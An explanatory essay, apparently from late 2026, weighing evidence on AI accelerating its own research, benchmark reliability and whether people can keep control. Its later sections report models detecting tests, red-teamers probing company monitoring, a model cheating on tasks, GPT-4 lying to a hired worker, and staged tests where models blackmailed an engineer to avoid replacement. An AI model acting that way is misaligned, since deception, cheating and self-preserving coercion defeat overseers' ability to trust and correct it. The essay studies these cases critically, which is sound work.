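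The exponent combines several things: how much a better model adds to research, how quickly the easy discoveries run out, and how far research depends on things a better model cannot supply, which people call bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed. Once AI has achieved most of that gain, further improvements in coding add almost nothing, and the feedback dies away unless AI also shortens the waiting.

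*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, gives estimates that fit this pattern. It estimates a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, but only about 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. By the same arithmetic, the two figures are consistent if engineering accounts for between a third and a half of what holds progress back.

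Bottlenecks can ease, though, because researchers who can code with almost no effort may choose different experiments, run smaller ones, or find ways to get more out of each chip. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, used Anthropic's figures to argue that something like this had happened. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If other work had taken half of everyone's time and could not be reduced, faster coding could at most have doubled the output of useful code. Kwa (2026) concluded that researchers' effective output had more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried.

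His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may not be true. One commenter on Kwa's note described a workplace where people could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi thinks the record already settles the matter. Writing in November 2025, he counted "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He says that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people, not models, devised every major advance in the design of AI systems between 2023 and 2025. One of his two graphs compares a smooth line of progress since 2012 with the sudden upward turn that an explosion would produce. The other compares the rise in research spending, from $52 billion to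 a projected $250 billion a year, with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

Neither graph is strong evidence. In the first, El Louadi plotted predicted performance rather than the performance of actual models. He calculated it from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, a formula under which performance improves smoothly as computing power grows. The line therefore could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI doing research, even if there had been one. The second graph shows exam scores, which cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, whatever is happening to their abilities.

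His count of zero is a better argument. No one had shown a system that kept improving itself without people, and that was still true a year later. But sixty years without such a system is weak evidence for either side. Good's prediction was about machines that match or surpass people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close, so believers and doubters would both have expected nothing to happen. Systems that do a good share of the research would provide stronger evidence.

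### What Anthropic measured

Most of that evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude directs the work while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research would carry over into the index. The index also measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which may be the easier part. Bar-Hillel said that the early successes in machine translation came from the easier part of that problem.

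Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, nonetheless extended the trend and calculated that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projected date depends heavily on the curve used. A straight line through the index's first and last figures reaches one half in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same figures reaches it in October 2026.

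AI doing more of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress, and Anthropic claimed less about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its production code and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In September it again found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

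Outsiders had reason to be wary of Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which the company had concluded that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of what other tests had since shown.

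People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR had experienced software developers do some tasks with AI and some without, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' own estimates of the benefit were quite unreliable. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The real benefit may have been larger than either estimate, because the experiment had lost some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

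### METR's report of November 2026

While examining Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, and internal surveys and documents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It does not accept payment for such work, though the AI companies it deals with give it free use of their models.

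METR's main estimate is that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

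Earlier in the year, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent jump came from a single model, Claude Mythos, and might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not repeat. METR, with data from several more models, said it was confident that computing power was not the explanation. Anthropic had kept adding computing power, but no faster than before.

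METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that the number is uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that share, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

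This evidence has several limitations. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. If it was a fifth below normal, the speed-up relative to a normal pace would be a factor of about 1.5. But METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration if automation of further research tasks is already adding to it.

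Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and its developer trial supports that caution. The gap between 12 and 2 may also be partly real, since someone who writes code 12 times faster can still spend hours waiting for a training run.

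METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. This bears directly on *r*, but it is one of the least secure findings. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, and METR says this removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on missing material, but readers have to trust its judgment more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details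 are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That may well be true, but a skeptic can still reasonably decline to change her view much based on evidence she cannot see.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and the situation grim. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

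The report also changes how we should read the public record. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of an essay where the "intelligence explosion" was, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied to arguments like this that the acceleration is visible only when you include models that companies haven't released. Including them does make a difference at Anthropic, where the company's own estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. But the report covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI's progress is speeding up.

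### Does the loop sustain itself?

A single doubling in the pace of AI progress can happen with or without an explosion. In the growth equation, a good AI research assistant that everybody adopts in the same year raises *c*, the speed of growth at a given level of capability. The pace of progress doubles, then holds steady or declines as discoveries get harder. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1, so that each improvement in the models increases the pace by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the pace keeps rising with each new generation of models while computing power and staff grow no faster than before.

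*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) examines this question, which in economic terms is about returns. A company can expect more progress if it pays for more research, but the loop sustains itself only if each round of progress is enough to produce the next, harder round.

People were still closely involved in AI development in October 2026. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central stages of training without people's help. But the researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

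Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends partly on the definition. It has begun if the term means AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses it. The Indian Express defines it as a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, and by that definition El Louadi's count is still zero. METR's report gives people who thought AI was contributing little to AI research reason to reconsider. But it doesn't estimate *r*, which is needed to support a claim that the explosion is under way.

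### Is the danger only in people?

Many critics reject the fourth step of the argument, in which people try to correct the system and fail. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they consider the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. Two of these, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, concern this step. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter and is a party to the dispute, but the arguments can be judged without relying on the paper's conclusions.

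According to the argument from human frailty, AI has no malice or ambition of its own. Any catastrophe would happen because people misused the system, built it badly or failed to watch it, so we should fear people rather than AI. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's is much the same argument, as is Fano's comparison with the knife.

The argument is persuasive because it is ambiguous about what counts as a human failing. If mistakes in stating a goal count, the premise is true, but so is the argument for runaway AI, which begins with such a mistake. Blaming the engineer who made it doesn't make the system any easier to stop. If only malice and carelessness count, the conclusion would be reassuring, because we could avoid disaster by being decent and careful. But the premise then assumes without proof that careful developers won't fail, which Bengio and others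 dispute.

Blaming people also doesn't make an outcome less likely or less serious. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes by which AI might lead to extinction, one of which involves only accidents and misuse. Their example is a system designed to find medicines, which researchers repurposed to design thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A person who used those designs would be to blame, but that wouldn't make the system safe.

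The argument is stronger as advice about responsibility. Calling an AI system "rogue" can make a company's decision to run it in a badly sealed environment sound like an act of nature. Hutchins and Dignum both made this point about the Hugging Face break-in, and it is a reason to require testing and impose liability whether or not AI systems can escape control.

### Can people step in along the way?

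According to the checkpoints argument, an uncontrollable system would be dangerous, but we would not arrive at one unawares. There are many stages between today's models and such a system, and at each one people can test what they have built, notice problems, and stop. Pinker has argued similarly that engineers do not hand control to a machine without first finding out how it behaves, and Blake Richards and colleagues have made a version of the case in the magazine *Noema*.

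Multiple checkpoints do help. If each of ten checkpoints has an even chance of catching a dangerous system, and the chances are independent, about one such system in a thousand gets past them all. That low figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system has some trait that defeats every test in the same way, at least one in twenty gets through, and adding more tests of the same kind won't catch those systems.

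Such a trait is plausible. A model that can tell when people are testing it could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. In a study that METR's *Notes* summarized in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor set AI agents to explore 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The study doesn't show that models behave worse when they don't detect a test, but it weakens El Louadi's claim that developers have cut rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude, since such rates come from tests. He also cites no figures for the claim.

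Monitoring AI systems already in use is another checkpoint, but so far it has had gaps. METR's *Updates* report that a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and that another, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI later in the year. They found several new weaknesses each time. The exercises were meant to find weaknesses, and the companies had invited them, so they are also evidence that the checkpoints are being improved.

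The checkpoints argument also faces Wiener's problem of speed. In the table above, when *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A review of fixed length that is fast enough at the first doubling is therefore too slow by the third or fourth. Even at the present pace, Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, during METR's 11-week examination of the company. If *r* is below 1, the intervals lengthen and the checkpoints argument becomes much stronger, so the dispute about checkpoints partly depends on the dispute about feedback.

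People must also be willing to stop at a checkpoint when they reach it. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down improvements to its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found the company moving about twice as fast as in earlier years. According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had "overall" understated the acceleration at the time, which suggests that outsiders who relied on the report would have noticed it late.

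None of this proves that people would fail to intervene. In the same months, the company allowed an outside review that it could have refused, and its chief executive issued a public warning. But the checkpoints argument assumes that people will notice in time and then act against their commercial interests, and the existence of stages does not ensure either. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a checkpoint, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and the report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

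## Are the abilities of AI systems overstated?

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before rests largely on test scores, which critics of AI hype have long distrusted. Some say that a language model can pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. Others accept that the models are capable but say that they fail too erratically to work alone, that tests leave out most of what makes work useful, or that companies will need decades to put the models' abilities to use. These objections lead to different predictions, some of which had held up much better than others by late 2026.

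### Form without meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but that language models are trained only on the forms. Their output still seems meaningful because people read fluent text as the work of somebody with beliefs and intentions, as Weizenbaum found with his chatbot ELIZA. This can cause harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post from "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew.

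The argument's predictions are unclear. The paper holds that language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form, but it doesn't specify those tasks, so a defender can add any newly solved task to the list. The experiments it cites give a firmer prediction. Researchers removed accidental cues from the wording of some tests of understanding and showed that models had done well by exploiting them. If models always succeeded this way, they would fail at problems that offer no such cues and resemble nothing in their training text.

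### The hardest tests

Two tests come close to those conditions. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps most of them unpublished. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

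The other test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it scored the best model at 0.5%. On the foundation's standard setup for comparing models, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

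The two FrontierMath figures are not quite comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50. With a wrong answer key, a right answer can be marked wrong, so the models of 2025 may have been better than their scores suggested. But even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of July 2025 had answered every faulty problem correctly, its true score would have been about 47%, less than half of Astra's.

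Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the software used with the model. It scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game. A skeptic can fairly object that people need no such help. But customers get the model and its software together, so the higher score may better show what the product can do, while the lower one may be more useful for comparing Astra with its rivals.

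Either way, the firm prediction failed. A system that could only recombine familiar strings of words would not have got far in either test. No score could settle whether the models understand anything. One premise of the argument has also weakened since 2021. The paper was about models such as BERT and GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. Developers now also reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests, which gives the models some information about what works as well as what people write.

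Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains more broadly that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was marketing from the start, and that John McCarthy and his co-authors wanted a name that would appeal to a funder and distance them from Wiener's cybernetics. People now use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, or supposedly recognise a criminal from a photograph. The new results do not refute this complaint, and it is a useful check on them, because Astra's success in mathematics is no reason to trust software that picks out criminals by their faces.

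The speed of the change surprised specialists too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. For decades, AI's builders had made the opposite mistake, promising too much too soon. However, the finding concerns benchmarks, and experts could underestimate progress on those and still be right about AI's effect on the economy.

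### Apple's puzzles

The most disputed evidence against the models came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could control, because they distrusted ordinary mathematics exams. On the AIME, an American competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, which suggested that the older problems were in the models' training data.

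One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

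On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium ones, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models neared that size, they began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Being given an explicit algorithm did not help them.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, replied the same month and identified one clear mistake in Apple's grading. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but Apple counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. This invalidates the results for the large river puzzles, but not for the smaller ones or the other three games.

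Lawsen next objected that the models had reached their output limit or had deliberately stopped short of it. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves space for 12 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most of the models failed before nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain those failures. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudged how much space they had, which is possible, but the evidence offered is an output posted on social media.

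The reply also reported a small experiment in which Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. Their answers were nearly always correct and took under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for a firm result. Writing such a program is also a textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

A third explanation is that small errors accumulate, which requires neither a failure of reasoning nor a decision to stop. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability p^T. At 99.9% per token, it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. Because the work doubles with every disk, a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. This does not explain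 Apple's oddest finding, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not dependably carry out a long, simple procedure without running code. This doesn't mean they could not reason. Most people would make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, and an agent that can run code could write a program to generate the moves.

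### Able but erratic

An AI system's mistakes matter more when nobody is checking its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which calls for research with a web browser and files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The study ran every task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in unfamiliar formats. It also asked the models how confident they were in their answers.

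The following arithmetic, which assumes that tries are independent, shows why five runs can tell a different story from one.

| Chance of success on each try | Succeeds at least once in five | Succeeds all five times | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |

The last column is (2p − 1)², the team's measure of consistency for a single task. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

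Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could still cause some to make mistakes. Their confidence came to match their overall accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it became no better a guide to which answers were wrong. Newer models broke the rules less often. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

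The trend is flat partly because of how the score works. A model whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% has improved, but its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. Some of the apparent stall in reliability may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail nearly every time. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and its newest models predate GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues' practical point still holds. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person reviews its work, but an unacceptable replacement for that person.

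### From scores to finished work

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on the reliability study, notes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products that use it are any good. He makes this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's site.

Even tests that imitate real work can give misleading scores. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs from actual software projects, and automated tests check each repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests make models look less capable, while leaked problems make them look more capable. Mistakes in another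 benchmark, τ-bench, lowered scores, although skeptics usually cite flawed benchmarks as evidence of inflation. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues left those out, accuracy rose across the board.

METR's time horizon is meant to relate a model's ability to real work. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and giving the same tasks to the model. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace somebody for 12 hours, because it fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length and real jobs are messier than test tasks.

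METR calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11 hours when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. That gap is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of one doubling roughly every four months. Quoting a single horizon for such a model therefore means choosing how to score cheating. The evidence for the rise up to 12 hours is stronger.

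Tasks with automatic scoring also don't test the judgment that research needs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. But the split between competent engineering and poor research fits the bottlenecks that limit how much AI can speed up its own development.

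Something similar happens in ordinary software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Before releasing a product, people have to review and test the code and decide whether anyone wants the product. A 30% rise in releases would be a large effect for most tools, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the growth in coding activity alone.

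Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that in the 1990s he and his colleagues in speech technology kept saying that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. It took nearly thirty more years and a different technology. He considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but thinks people tell comfortable stories about them, such as that dividing a job among many cooperating agents makes a system more capable. In his own trials on planning trips, a single agent did as well as several when given the same amount of computing, though he has yet to publish the details. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the elaborate products that vendors sell and, if anything, evidence for the abilities of the model inside them, since it managed the whole job alone.

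### How fast does real ability spread?

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that even if the models can do the work, the effects will come slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts transformative economic and social change "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, making products, first using those products, and the slower changes in organisations and law that let people get the full benefit. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model relaxes only some of them.

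This prediction is about use, so benchmark results have little bearing on it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up, argues that readers should not adopt the view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Its evidence is about how people use the AI they already have. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months, but this mostly shows that curious people will try something new, and the next 100 million apparently took another year.

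Later figures are mixed but mostly fit this pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The persuasion prediction now looks shakier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This does not yet refute the prediction, because few people would say that giving to charity is acting against their own interest, even though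 it costs them something. The forecasting prediction will be hard to test cleanly, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect human forecasters to improve by using AI themselves.

*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. Whether the pace can change depends partly on whether AI needs real-world experience to improve, because if it does, slow adoption also slows the technology. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that needs such experience. Their developers had to run field trials to gather data for the next version, and laboratory tests would not have revealed that Waymo's cars would honk at one another all night in a crowded car park.

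This argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which are the first to use their own models and need no outside approval to use them in research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the systems and better design would not remove them. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

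### Ability and control

The claim that AI models have no real abilities is wrong if it means that they only echo their training text and fail on anything new. A narrower criticism is still valid. Sellers treat high test scores as a guarantee of dependable, useful work, and buyers often get less than that. Pieraccini holds this view and still finds the models astonishing.

Neither finding shows whether people could lose control of such systems. Tests mostly measure what a model achieves when people give it a task and want it to succeed. To escape human control, an agent would also have to pursue something its operators did not want, have the access to do it, and get past any monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first making sure it has the right goals, and that such control is not particularly hard. Pieraccini describes a modest version of it, saying that an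 agent that can read customer records should not also be able to issue refunds.

An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. An agent that succeeds one time in ten is useless for keeping accounts, but a break-in has to succeed only once, and the agent has a 41% chance of at least one success in five tries. Companies also run many agents. If one run in 10,000 caused harm, a million runs would produce about a hundred harmful cases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

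In March 2026 a skeptic could reasonably say that a system that got lost in a simple game was unlikely to outwit its operators. By September, the best model's scores no longer supported that argument. But the cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol so hard to measure is a small instance of misalignment, and it is better evidence about control than the scores are. Ability rankings don't measure how often agents cheat outside tests or how easily people can stop them.

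## What do reported cases of AI "going rogue" show?

Ability scores reveal little about control, so both sides argue largely from incidents in which an AI system reportedly did something that nobody wanted. Some of these incidents never took place. Others took place inside tests that researchers had designed to provoke them. In 2026, some involved break-ins at organisations that had no part in any test. Four questions help to sort them:

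1. Did it happen, or was it a thought experiment or a staged test?
2. What had people told the system to do?
3. Who describes it, and in what words?
4. What would a dull explanation predict?

A mundane explanation doesn't require a hidden plan. The system may have followed a badly written instruction, made a mistake, or imitated something in its training text. Such explanations are often right, and even wrong ones are useful because they can be tested. If an agent broke a rule because of its instructions, for example, it should stop when somebody rewrites them.

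### Stories that shrank

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook described chatbots that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. Within weeks newspapers reported that the company had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The bots did produce lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". But the training rewarded them for the value of the items they won, and when they practised against each other, nothing in it favoured good English. If that caused their wording to drift, the drift should stop once the training also favours English. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they made that change, and the bots kept to English.

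The drone story never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing a strike. After more training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still thought the outcome plausible, and he may be right, since the story follows the same logic as Wiener's bottle factory. It is an argument about what a drone might do, but a person made up the ending, so it isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

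In another well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) and falsely told him it was blind. The story comes from a real test, which OpenAI described when it released the model in 2023. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. People who retell the story often leave out both details. Nobody has published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much coaxing the lie took.

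Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, was a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Screenshots soon spread of agents founding a religion and proposing a language that people could not read. Agents did post there in large numbers, but their owners could tell them what to write, and the site had no reliable way of checking that a poster was an agent. The security company Wiz found an unprotected database that listed about 17,000 owners for some 1.5 million registered agents. Language models learn from decades of forum posts and science fiction, so one would expect a model told that it is on a forum with other AIs to write about machine religions, whether or not it has any beliefs or intentions. The open database was probably the more serious problem, because anyone who found it could have posted as any of the agents.

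### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of tests that it openly described as staged. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. The researchers gave a model access to the email of a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept its replacement or to threaten to expose the engineer.

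Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a harsher scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most did so when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and warned that its experiments forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options.

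The chance that an agent blackmails somebody in ordinary use is the chance that it ends up in a situation like the one in the test, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses blackmail. The 96% rate estimates only the second number, and only for one script. If the situation came up once in ten million sessions, a 96% rate would mean roughly one blackmail in ten million sessions, but if it came up once in a thousand, the rate would be roughly one in a thousand, which would be a disaster.

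### What apes have to do with it

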